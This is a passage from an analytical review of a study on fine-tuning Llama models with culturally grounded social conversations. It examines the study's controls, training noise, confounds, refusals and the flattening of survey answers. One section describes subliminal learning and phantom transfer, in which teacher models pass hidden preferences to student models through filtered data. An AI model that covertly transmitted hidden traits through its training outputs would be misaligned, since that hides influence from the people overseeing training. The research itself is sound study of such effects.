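They built the first control, called Wiki, from Wikipedia's general pages on the cultures of the five countries, such as "Culture of Germany". They gave GPT-4 three consecutive paragraphs at a time, chosen at random, and asked it to write a factual conversation based on them. This produced 200 conversations, compared with 509 in the social set. Since GPT-4 wrote these and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the social ones, the two sets may also differ in style.

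The second, CK_Roleplaying, removes that difference. Llama 3.1 70B again plays the same pairs of characters as in the social conversations. But the researchers replaced each setting with the name of a cultural concept, such as Kung Pao chicken, and each goal with a wish to share facts about it. The concepts cover topics like food, holidays, dances and music. Each pair has two conversations, for a total of about 1,000 if the researchers discarded none.

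This factual role-play is the best-matched of the five controls. If the student improved only because it picked up the teacher's style or got used to playing a character with a Chinese or Mexican name, it should improve with this control too.

### Results

The table gives averages over the five countries, with questions in English. The KL gain is the reduction in KL divergence compared with the untrained model, so a negative number means the answers moved away from the survey. The row for social conversations alone repeats the earlier ablation without intent notes.

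| Training data | Accuracy | KL divergence | KL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.62% | 0.6011 | – |
| GSM8K | 32.87% | 0.5902 | 0.0109 |
| MathChat | 32.60% | 0.5818 | 0.0193 |
| Long MathChat | 31.56% | 0.6041 | −0.0030 |
| Wiki | 32.38% | 0.6010 | 0.0001 |
| CK_Roleplaying | 31.51% | 0.6130 | −0.0119 |
| Social conversations alone | 34.53% | 0.5704 | 0.0307 |
| Full CLCA | 39.73% | 0.5112 | 0.0899 |

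Liu and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge alone "does not impact the model's performance", and that the gains come mainly from social interaction.

The controls helped much less than full CLCA. CLCA's KL gain was 4.7 times that of MathChat, the best control. With CLCA, the model also answered about 3.6 more of the 44 questions correctly for the average persona, while no control added more than 0.6. Full CLCA was the only version to score above the roughly 36% expected from random guessing.

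The Wiki facts changed at least some of the model's answers, because accuracy rose by 0.76 percentage points even though the KL gain was almost exactly zero. An average gain of zero could hide an improvement for Germany and an equal deterioration for Japan. Liu and colleagues publish no country-by-country results for the controls, so nobody can check this from the paper. The near-zero gain is evidence against the claim that these facts moved answers towards the target cultures on average, but it is little evidence on whether facts change answers at all.

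The controls may also have been at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues seem to have used the same training settings for all the datasets. If they picked these settings because CLCA scored well with them, the settings were tuned for CLCA but not for the arithmetic or the cultural facts.

### Taking the intent notes into account

The controls probably include only CLCA's conversation task. Liu and colleagues mention no intent task for any of them, and their illustration of the arithmetic data contains conversations but no notes. The factual role-play is harder to judge because they made it with "the same data generation pipeline" as CLCA, which could include the notes.

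If the controls had no notes, comparing them with full CLCA attributes any effect of the notes to social interaction. The fair comparison is with the model trained on social conversations alone. Its KL gain was 0.0307, about a third of the 0.0899 for the full method.

| Control | KL gain | Share of the 0.0307 | Remaining advantage of social conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0109 | 36% | 0.0198 |
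| MathChat | 0.0193 | 63% | 0.0114 |
| Long MathChat | −0.0030 | none | 0.0337 |
| Wiki | 0.0001 | under 1% | 0.0306 |
| CK_Roleplaying | −0.0119 | none | 0.0426 |

Arithmetic dialogue from MathChat produced 63% of the gain from social conversations, so on this comparison the social content itself would account for only the remaining 0.0114. The social conversations had a clearer advantage in accuracy, which they raised by 2.91 percentage points, compared with 0.98 for MathChat.

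But MathChat may not be the right arithmetic control. The joined dialogues are closer in length to the social conversations, and they produced no gain. The social conversations outperformed the joined dialogues by 0.0337, slightly more than their gain over the untrained model. So whether arithmetic explains most of the effect or none of it depends on which of these two very similar datasets is used as the control.

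The comparison with CK_Roleplaying is better evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion. Its conversations have the same characters and teacher as the social ones, yet the model did worse after training on them than before. The social conversations are 0.0426 ahead, the largest difference in the table. If the factual role-play did include intent notes, the fair comparison would be with full CLCA, and the difference would be 0.1018.

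Adding notes to the social conversations lowered the divergence by a further 0.0592, but no control shows whether notes would have done the same for conversations about food and festivals. The KL gains below assume that CK_Roleplaying had no notes.

| Conversations | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.0307 | 0.0899 |
| Factual role-play | −0.0119 | not reported |

If the missing result were close to −0.01, notes would help only when they explain social dealings, and the case for social interaction would be much stronger. A result around 0.05 would suggest that writing notes about a speaker's purpose helps no matter what the speakers are discussing. The researchers would have to keep statements about norms out of the notes on the factual conversations, or at least count them, because those statements might otherwise be the source of any gain.

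The five controls also cover only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and colleagues trained four smaller models only on social conversations, and their KL gains were 0.0249, 0.0115, 0.0017 and −0.0006. Three of these are smaller than the 0.0193 that Llama 3.1 8B gained from arithmetic dialogue. Without controls for the smaller models, we cannot tell whether social conversations improved them more than arithmetic dialogue would have.

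### How much could be chance

Liu and colleagues report a single training run for each dataset and give no confidence intervals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does give them when it compares a model trained on harmful data with the same model trained on harmless data. The model trained on harmful data gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest 12 percentage points less often, with a 95% interval from 8 to 17 points. A preliminary test had found a drop of about 18 points, but it used so few questions that the interval ran from about 7 to 30.

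The limited size of the test may not be the main source of chance differences here. The standard error of a model's accuracy would be only 0.1 percentage points if its 220,000 survey answers were all independent, but the model answers the same 44 questions for every persona. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work in which standard errors that allow for such repetition were more than three times as large as those that assume independence. Even a standard error of 0.3 points would be small next to the 2.91-point rise in accuracy from social conversations.

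Repeating the training can change the result much more. A random seed determines a LoRA adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to improve a model's reasoning in Greek and built five more training sets. They then trained one version three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain. They estimate that the variation from training was about twice the error from the choice of test questions.

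Their models, adapter settings and test all differ from Liu and colleagues', so the 7.7 points can't be applied to the survey. One bad run out of three also looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. But the problem isn't confined to Greek. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found large differences between five seeds on several standard language tests, and warns against relying on one. There is less evidence about the kind of behaviour a values survey measures. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that researchers rarely compare seeds because training is expensive, and that the effect of LoRA's randomness on such biases is largely unexplored.

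The two MathChat controls give a rough idea of the noise in this experiment. They consist of the same kind of dialogue, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the number of turns makes no difference. If so, the two should score alike, but their KL divergences differ by 0.0223. That is nearly twice the 0.0114 by which social conversations beat MathChat, and about three quarters of the gain of social conversations over the untrained model. The gap between the controls could instead be a real effect, perhaps because joining two unrelated problems makes worse training data. In that case, the form of a conversation affects the score even when its subject is arithmetic, and the conclusion about turns is wrong.

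Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of training runs that each dataset would need:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the true difference between two datasets and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. With n runs per dataset, a researcher has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the gap between the MathChat controls is entirely noise, the estimate of σ is 0.0223/√2, or about 0.016. An estimate from two runs is very uncertain, so the following numbers only indicate the scale.

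| Social conversations alone, compared with | Difference in KL divergence | Runs needed per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MathChat | 0.0114 | 41 |
| GSM8K | 0.0198 | 14 |
| Wiki | 0.0306 | 6 |
| Long MathChat | 0.0337 | 5 |
| CK_Roleplaying | 0.0426 | 3 |

The spread of all five controls leads to a similar conclusion. Their KL gains average 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The gain from social conversations alone is 2.3 standard deviations above that average, which is not quite statistically significant with only five values for comparison. Full CLCA's gain is about seven standard deviations above it, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation treats the five datasets as if they were repeated runs of one, so real differences between them may make the noise look larger than it is.

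A useful repeat of the experiment would need only modest computing time. Liu and colleagues take three to four hours per country to test a model of this size on the survey with a single graphics processor, or 15 to 20 hours for all five countries. Three runs each of the social conversations and the factual role-play would therefore take 90 to 120 hours of testing, plus training time. Settling the comparison with MathChat would take 41 runs per dataset, or well over a thousand hours of testing.

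## Checking whether the training sets differ in anything else

The best-matched comparison is between the social conversations alone and CK_Roleplaying, in which the same pairs of characters share facts about dishes and festivals. The social conversations did better by 0.0426 in KL divergence. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to social interaction, but that is justified only if the two sets of text are otherwise alike. They differ in several other ways, most of which favour the social conversations.

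### Norms of conduct and facts about artefacts

The two sets differ in subject as well as form. Only the social conversations are about how people treat each other. Written norms and descriptions of national values also helped shape these conversations. Mexico's description, for example, includes "highly hierarchical" and "highly indulgent". A plain list of norms might have moved the student's answers as far as the conversations did, but none of the five controls is such a list.

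The full method's training data also includes explicit norms. If there is one intent note per turn, the data contains about 3,300 notes, about 1,260 of which cite a cultural expectation. Training on the notes alone had almost no effect, but this is a weak test of whether stating norms is enough. Most of the notes state no norm, and the student was learning to explain someone else's remark, whereas in the survey it has to answer as a person.

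The teacher's instructions also overlap with the test. The Inglehart–Welzel map's scale from traditional to secular values is based partly on whether people want children to learn independence, determination, religious faith and obedience, and whether they would welcome greater respect for authority. All five questions are among the 44 in the test. The teacher receives only a phrase such as "moderately secular", so it can't copy the answers, but the phrase summarises part of what the test measures. Liu and colleagues probably gave the teacher the same descriptions for the factual role-play, since they used the same pipeline, but characters discussing a topic like Kung Pao chicken have few chances to act on them.

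### Filtering for cultural fit

Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4's filter only for the social data. They may also have applied it to the factual role-play, but they mention no filter for the Wiki conversations or the arithmetic.

Without filtering, the social conversations had a KL gain of 0.0372, which is 0.0491 more than the factual role-play. The full method's lead was 0.1018, so filtering might account for about half of it. Filtering can't easily account for the whole lead, because the unfiltered social data still did nearly twice as well as MathChat, the best control.

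But the unfiltered set probably still included the intent notes, and the controls probably had none. Liu and colleagues report no run that removes both the filtering and the notes. If filtering matters as much without the notes as with them, the gain from social conversations alone would fall from 0.0307 to about 0.013. That is less than the 0.0193 from arithmetic dialogue, but still better than the factual role-play.

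### Size, and facts the model already knows

The sets also differ in size, and so in how often training adjusts the student's weights. Liu and colleagues train on eight examples at a time and go through the data three times. The estimates below assume that they used these settings for every set, and that each side of a conversation and each note counts as one example.

| Training data | Contents | Weight updates |
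|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 200 conversations | 75 to 150 |
| Social conversations alone | 509 conversations, each used twice | about 380 |
| CK_Roleplaying | about 1,000 conversations, if none discarded | 380 to 760 |
| Full CLCA | 509 conversations used twice, and about 3,300 notes | about 1,600 |

Wiki received the least training by far, and the adapter settings also make each update unusually weak. The usual formula multiplies the adapter by a setting called alpha divided by the rank, which here is 0.1/4, or 0.025. Many researchers set alpha equal to the rank, which makes this multiplier 1. Wiki's gain of almost exactly zero may therefore mean only that the student had barely changed. This explanation doesn't apply to the factual role-play, which contains about twice as many conversations as the social set.

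The student, Llama 3.1 8B, may also have predicted the cultural facts well already, because its original training almost certainly included text about German and Chinese culture. Training on text that a model already predicts well changes its weights little, which would put both cultural controls at a disadvantage.

Familiar text can still change a model if the training is heavy enough. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles about ten cultures, using adapters of rank 64 and six passes through the data. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 45 to 26, probably in part because it became worse at following instructions. To find out how much Liu and colleagues' much lighter training changed the student, a researcher could test it on the facts before and after. The researcher could also build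 the control from facts that the student gets wrong at first, perhaps about small festivals that few websites mention.

### Conversations from another country

Liu and colleagues seem to have trained each student on the conversations from all five countries together. They never trained one on a single country's conversations and tested it on another's. The improvement on German answers could therefore come from the German conversations, from the Japanese ones, or from practice at playing any character.

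This gap doesn't affect the comparison between social interaction and facts, but it leaves the claim about direction untested.

Adilazuarda and colleagues, who share team members with Liu and colleagues, ran a similar test with a different outcome measure. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures and had every adapter judge whether texts from each culture were offensive. If the adapters had learned their own cultures, the Korean adapter, for example, should have done best on Korean texts. After training on World Values Survey answers, Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no such pattern.

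They summarise the pattern in a score called C-DIST:

C-DIST = (1/n) × Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Here Mⱼᵢ is the accuracy, measured by F1, of the adapter for culture j on texts from culture i. The score divides each adapter's result on its own culture by the best result any adapter achieved on that culture, then averages these ratios over the n cultures. Adilazuarda and colleagues interpret a higher score as better preservation of cultural differences. Llama scored 0.76 after training on survey answers, 0.81 with Wikipedia, 0.85 with stated norms and example situations, and 0.89 with survey answers and norms combined.

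The score has a serious flaw, because ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.92 after survey training, and that could mean either that its adapters had learned ten different cultures or that they hardly differed. For the survey test, a subtraction would be clearer:

Specificity = average KL gain on the adapter's own country − average KL gain on the other countries

Suppose training on German conversations lowers the divergence from German answers by 0.10 and from the other countries' answers by 0.08 on average. Only 0.02 of the reduction would then be specific to Germany.

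The teacher's descriptions of Britain and Germany differ on only two of eight points, so conversations from one country should help somewhat with answers for the other. If the conversations carry cultural values, German conversations should help more with British answers than with Chinese answers.

### Traits passed on by the teacher

A teacher model can pass on traits through text that has nothing to do with them, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loves owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy often named the owl.

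Llama 3.1 70B was given a description of each country's values before it wrote the social conversations, much as the owl-loving model wrote its numbers. If those values, or the model's own opinions, left traces in everything it wrote, the student's answers could have moved towards the survey results whatever the characters did. That would have favoured the social conversations over the arithmetic and over the Wiki conversations, which GPT-4 wrote.

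Liu and colleagues trained small adapters, a method that makes such transfer easier. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect depends on adapters. Feng and colleagues corrected this by showing that full training also transfers the preference given enough data, such as 500,000 sequences.

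The CK_Roleplaying result removes much of this worry. Any trace that the teacher leaves in all its writing should also be in that training set, yet training on it moved the student's answers away from the survey.

Subliminal learning is also much weaker between different models, and Liu and colleagues' teacher is almost nine times the size of their student. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats. Llama named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student trained on the same sequences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, but only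 18% did when the two differed in size. Among the students that did, the typical increase was 35.3 percentage points with the same model and 1.9 with different sizes. These were tiny models, with at most 410 million weights. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and in other models it mostly disappeared when the test prompt differed from the training prompt.

Hidden preferences pass between models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to it. Students from other model families still learn the preference from the remaining answers. To find out how, Feng and colleagues examined a dataset whose teacher favoured Catholicism, and found words like "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. When they rebuilt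 the dataset with a stricter filter, students with rank-1 adapters named Catholicism about half as often.

If hidden preferences are passed on through such hints of meaning, the factual role-play is only a partial control. A preference for deference can show in a scene between a junior and a senior researcher, but hardly in a conversation about peanuts and chillies. The control therefore rules out traces that appear in all of the teacher's text, but not opinions that appear only on certain subjects. These opinions might be Llama's own and match the survey by chance. That is less likely because a teacher from another model family, Qwen2.5 32B, also produced a gain, of 0.039.

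GPT-4's filter could also pass on opinions. Feng and colleagues describe a method that selects the examples in an existing dataset that best fit a prompt expressing a love of owls, without writing any new text. Student models trained on these examples come to like owls. GPT-4 likewise selected conversations by how well it judged them to fit a culture.

Having another model reword the conversations might not remove these traces. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that Gisler, He and Qiu showed that a hidden bias survives faithful paraphrasing. It is more promising to train control students on text from the same teacher without the trait, as Tang and colleagues did. Here, Llama 3.1 70B would write the same scenes without any description of national values, or with Japan's description in the German scenes. If a student trained on these scenes improved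 just as much, the descriptions would not be the source of the gain.

### What any fine-tuning does to a questionnaire

Like the arithmetic runs, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that unrelated training can change a model's answers. The researchers gave four models a political questionnaire before and after fine-tuning. It has 62 statements and produces a social and an economic score, each from −10 to +10. Four of the training sets were political, such as news articles labelled by leaning. The other four were meant to be neutral, and included film reviews, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. The researchers also varied the wording of the prompt and the text-generation settings, which gave them 2,693 completed tests.

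The neutral data changed the scores about as often as the political data. The change from the original models was statistically significant in 26 of 32 comparisons for neutral data and 24 of 32 for political data. Mathematics problems moved the economic score of Llama 3 8B by 3.2 points, while political questions and answers moved it by only 0.4.

The content still affected how the scores moved. For example, neutral conversations moved Llama's social score 0.8 points in one direction, and political conversations moved it 1.5 points in the other. Some of these differences may come from chance in training. Kamal and colleagues trained models with three different seeds on one dataset, but they compared only the quality of the models' summaries, not their political scores.

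The questionnaire has no correct answers, so a move in any direction counts as a change, whereas Liu and colleagues' score improves only if answers move towards the survey. Shifts in random directions would add noise to the results for every training set without favouring any, but they would still make a single run hard to interpret. For two of the four models, the effect of fine-tuning on both scores also depended on how the researchers worded the prompt, and Liu and colleagues used only one wording.

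### A better set of comparisons

A new experiment could separate these explanations with five arms.

| Arm | What the student reads | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact facts | Two characters explain how cooks make Kung Pao chicken | Whether cultural facts are enough |
| Norms without conversation | Plain sentences, such as "Junior researchers in China speak humbly to senior ones" | Whether stating the norms is enough |
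| Conversation without norm labels | A junior and a senior researcher in China settle a disagreement, with no notes | Whether interaction is enough |
| Conversation from the wrong country | The same kind of scene, set in a country other than the one in the test | Whether the culture has to match |
| Social conversation without cultural content | Two people with no stated nationality settle a disagreement | Whether practice at social role-play is enough |

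Llama 3.1 70B would write all the text, and every arm would have the same number of words and weight updates. GPT-4 would check only the quality of the writing, because the filter for cultural fit would not work on the last arm, which has no culture to fit. The researchers would also leave the descriptions of national values out of the teacher's instructions, or add them only in a separate run. They would choose the training settings using survey questions that are not in the test, and ask each test question in several wordings.

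The wrong-country arm needs no extra training if each country has its own adapter, since the German adapter can also answer as Japanese respondents. Based on the rough noise estimate from the two MathChat controls, six runs per arm would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.03. If only the conversation and culture-free adapters answer for all five countries, testing with one wording per question would take 720 to 960 hours on one graphics processor, or four to five days on eight. Each additional wording would add the same amount of time.

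| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Stated norms do as well as conversation | The subject of the text matters, and interaction adds little |
| Only conversations from the right country help | Interaction can pass on a particular culture's values |
| Conversations from any country help equally | The student gets better at playing survey respondents, but learns no particular culture |
| Conversations without cultural content help equally | Practice at social role-play explains the gain |
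| Artefact facts do as well as conversation | The earlier difference came from chance, filtering or unequal training |
| No arm helps | The original gain depended on the notes, the filter or the value descriptions |

The real results would probably be a mixture, which the arms would roughly break down. Suppose the gains were 0.04 for conversations from the right country, 0.025 for those from the wrong one, 0.02 for conversations without culture, 0.015 for stated norms and zero for artefact facts. Half of the 0.04 would come from practice at social role-play, and 0.015 would be specific to the country. Since training on stated norms also produced a gain of 0.015, the researchers could not tell whether the student needed the conversations to learn the country-specific part. They would also have to test the norms adapters on other countries to see whether that gain was country-specific too.

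If conversations did work better than stated norms, another arm would help explain why, since conversations also differ from a list of norms in showing particular people in a particular situation. The teacher could retell each scene as a short third-person story with the same characters, conflict and outcome but no dialogue. If the stories worked as well as the conversations, the student would need examples of conduct but not the exchange of turns.

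## Checking whether a better survey score means changed values

A controlled comparison can show that social conversations raised the survey score, but not what the rise means. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise as closer agreement with a culture's values. The score could also rise because the model answers more of the questions, or because it gives a country's most common answer for everyone in that country.

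### Answering more questions

A model's survey accuracy can rise without any change in its views if it stops refusing questions. For example, a model that refuses 20% of the questions and gets 40% of the others right has an accuracy of 0.80 × 40%, or 32%, because refusals count as wrong. If training stops the refusals, and the model does equally well on the questions it used to refuse, its accuracy rises to 40%. Full CLCA raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by about the same amount, from 31.6% to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues don't report how often any model refused, before or after training, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer refusals.

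Refusal rates vary too much between studies to supply the missing figure. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) asked Llama 3.2 3B, one of the seven models in the main study, ten World Values Survey questions directly. The model refused 10% of the time when the prompt named only a country, and 30% when the prompt described a person's opinions in detail. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused 0.24% of 82,935 requests, and that three other models never refused.

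Answers in the wrong format can have the same effect. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a Llama model gave usable answers 99.99% of the time when the prompt described the respondent in the first person, but only 77.28% of the time when it used the third person. Some of the unusable answers contained computer code, and others listed the options without choosing one. Fine-tuning doesn't always help. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found more invalid answers from a fine-tuned model than from models with persona prompts.

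The published scores give conflicting evidence on refusals. If the untrained Llama 3.1 8B refused nine typical questions out of the 44 for every persona and otherwise answered exactly as the trained model does, its accuracy would be 31.6% and its Jensen–Shannon distance 0.513, which both match the published figures. But its KL divergence would be about 1.8, three times the published 0.60, if the researchers replaced the zero in the KL formula with 0.001. So either the model refused less often than this, or the researchers' calculation penalised refusals much less heavily than this assumes.

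Models do sometimes refuse a question completely, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded questions that at least one model refused in this way, including one asking respondents to place themselves on a left-right political scale. Rarer refusals, on as few as 4% of answers, could explain all of CLCA's gain in KL divergence. But ending them would raise accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, whereas CLCA raised it by 8.1.

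The control arms make it less likely that refusals fully explain the better score. Accuracy stayed between 31.5% and 32.9% after training on arithmetic or cultural facts, so any refusals that were lowering it must have continued. The factual role-play also taught the model to speak as a person with a name, an age and a nationality. For refusals to be the full explanation, social conversations would have to discourage them in a way that factual role-play does not. That is possible, because characters with goals express wishes and opinions, which characters describing a festival rarely do.

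### Giving everyone the same answer

A model can also score better by attributing the majority's opinion to a whole country. If 60% of people agree with a survey statement and 40% disagree, a model that answers "disagree" for every persona has an accuracy of 40% and a KL divergence of 0.92. If training switches its answer to "agree" for every persona, accuracy rises to 60% and the divergence falls to 0.51. Both scores improve, although the model still shows no disagreement among the country's people.

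Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar narrowing in six models after cultural fine-tuning. They trained the models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then tested them with the personas of 80 other people per country, using 31 questions in three wordings each. To compare two answers a and b to a question with K ordered options, they give partial credit for near misses, as AlKhamissi and colleagues' soft score does:

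s(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (K − 1)

If the options have no order, two different answers always score 0. Alignment is the average similarity, s, between the model's answer and the real respondent's. Diversity is the average of 1 − s between the model's answers for personas from different countries. The researchers multiply both by 100.

Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every trained model. Real respondents scored 37.9 for diversity. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in most of the CLCA comparisons, are typical.

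| | Untrained | Trained on survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 24.5 | 3.9 | 37.9 |
| Answers matching the most common human answer | 41.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Different options used per question | 2.31 | 1.65 | 3.61 |

The trained model gave the most common human answer more often than people did. On some questions, models gave a middle option instead. For example, 53.8% of people said they trust people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" for everyone. Zhang and colleagues see this as a cautious choice that stays near most people's answers, though "somewhat" would have been closer on average.

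High diversity isn't good in itself, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that answered at random would also have it. Some of the diversity that training removed may have been noise. But a score of 3.9 means the model gave nearly the same answers whichever country and person the prompt described.

Their explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. The rank of a model's internal representations is roughly the number of independent directions in which they can vary. This differs from the rank of a LoRA adapter, which limits the added weights. A model needs many directions to distinguish Nigerian pensioners from Nigerian students, and both from people in Uruguay. On this account, fine-tuning uses only a few, so the model learns the strongest pattern in the data, often the majority's answer, at the expense of weaker ones.

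Zhang and colleagues looked for such a bottleneck by recording the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooling them. After training, less than 10% of the original pool was still active in most cases. The newly active neurons numbered less than half the original pool for most models. This fits the hypothesis, but a count of active neurons is only an indirect measure of rank. The researchers also didn't train a model on unrelated text to see whether its pool would shrink too, and they say their analysis doesn't prove the cause.

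### How much disagreement survives within a country

Zhang and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, which can hide variation in the underlying probabilities. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this possibility on World Values Survey questions from 12 countries. The main measure is a ratio:

σᵣ = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

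For each question within each country, Ziaei calculates the ratio of variation in the model's answers to variation in people's answers, so it measures disagreement within a country, not differences between countries. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means the model gives everyone the same answer.

The results below follow Llama 3.1 70B through later stages of training by other researchers, then through Ziaei's training on survey answers. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

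| Stage | Accuracy | σᵣ, Western countries | σᵣ, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text predictor | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss of variety in the answers came with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models in the CLCA experiments had all been instruction-tuned, so their answers may already have been too uniform. Training on survey answers then raised accuracy but narrowed the answers further. The final model kept 87% of the spread in human answers for the United Kingdom and 11% for Nigeria.

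Randomness in text generation didn't restore the spread. When Ziaei let the final model choose answers in proportion to their probabilities, only 3.7% of them changed, and the overall ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. On whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries, which erased the differences between countries as well as those within them. Kenyans' own answers averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale where 1 means never.

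GPT-4o gave the same uniform answer without any survey training. But when Ziaei asked it to state how likely each answer was and drew answers from those probabilities, the spread on this question rose to the human level. GPT-4o therefore had some information about disagreement that its single answers left out. The method lowered its accuracy across all the questions by about 12 percentage points.

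Even an accurate predictor loses some of the spread in human answers, because people with the same persona often disagree and its best guess is the same answer for all of them. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor that knew only the persona would keep about 31% of the human spread on average. The estimate for Nigeria is also 31%, so a model that keeps 11% there has lost differences it could have inferred from the personas.

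Even a score that compares whole distributions can improve while the spread of answers shrinks sharply. Ziaei trained another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward for answers that were common among people in the country. The model's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, and its Wasserstein distance from people's answers improved from 1.01 to 0.84. But its spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

CLCA may not narrow answers in this way, because its training conversations contain no survey answers that would push the model towards a particular option. A model that always gave each country's most common answer would score well above CLCA's 39.7%. But the CLCA-trained model could still have moved towards the majority's answer on some questions, and Liu and colleagues report no measure of spread that would show this.

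### Using dilemmas

A model can avoid taking a position on a survey scale by choosing a middle rating. In Dang and colleagues' direct survey test, 40% of the answers from one model, Qwen 3 4B, were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. They therefore turned survey questions into dilemmas. For example, a question about how important religion is in your life became a scenario in which a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change.

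Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, which concern families, workplaces and the law, and the researchers kept 600. They cover ten survey topics on the Inglehart–Welzel map's two scales, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. The researchers don't have the model write an answer. They read off the scores, called logits, that it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word, and convert them into a probability:

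P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

Here z₊ is the score for the secular or self-expressive option and z₋ is the score for its opposite. If z₊ is 1 higher than z₋, P is 0.73. This method shows how strongly a model leans towards an option, whereas a written answer of "A" looks the same whether its probability is 51% or 99%. The formula ignores every word except "A" and "B", so it produces a result even when the model would have refused to answer, but that result may not reflect anything the model would write.

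All three models, which have 3 to 4 billion weights each, appeared more secular and self-expressive on the map when tested with the dilemmas than with the direct questions.

Dang and colleagues also shifted the models' choices without retraining them. They compared a model's internal activity when it read a dilemma followed by the secular option with its activity when it read the same dilemma followed by the traditional one. They averaged this difference over many dilemmas, then added a multiple of it to the model's activity while it answered new ones. They did the same for the other scale. To see whether they could move one scale alone, they calculated

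E = |movement on the other scale| / |movement on the intended scale|

The ratio would be zero if only the intended scale moved. It was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so the other scale moved about three quarters as far as the intended one. Adding a detailed description of a person from the target country lowered the ratios to between 0.53 and 0.74.

The two scales are also related among people, with a correlation of 0.474 between countries' positions, so the models may have learned a real connection between values. The comparison is rough because a correlation and a ratio of movements measure different things.

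This connection matters for CLCA because Liu and colleagues tested only one of the survey's 13 categories. Training that changes a model's answers about obedience may also change its answers about religion or abortion. If the model has come closer to a culture's values in general, its answers in the other categories should also move towards that culture's survey answers. If they move away, the gain in one category is misleading.

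### The case for surveys

Unlike most dilemmas, surveys come with answers from large samples of people, which researchers need to test the claim about direction. Dang and colleagues did give their dilemmas and the original survey questions to 65 people in Vietnam. On six of the ten topics, people's survey answers were significantly correlated with their choices in the dilemmas. But for one of the six, trust, the correlation was negative, so the trust dilemmas seem to measure something else. National pride and happiness showed no clear relation. People's choices in a dilemma about holidays at work may depend on their views on fairness or employers as well as religion.

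Liu and colleagues also used the same survey questions, personas and scoring for every training set. A badly worded question or an unrepresentative sample could therefore distort every model's absolute score, but it can't easily explain why training on social conversations did better than training on factual role-play. Explaining that gap would take a flaw that affects the models differently, such as a fall in refusals after social training.

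CLCA also faces a harder test than the models of Zhang and colleagues, which were trained on other people's answers to the same survey questions. The CLCA student was trained on conversations about matters such as research projects and directions to a restroom. Its gain therefore required some transfer from conversations to survey questions, even if only a greater tendency to answer carried over.

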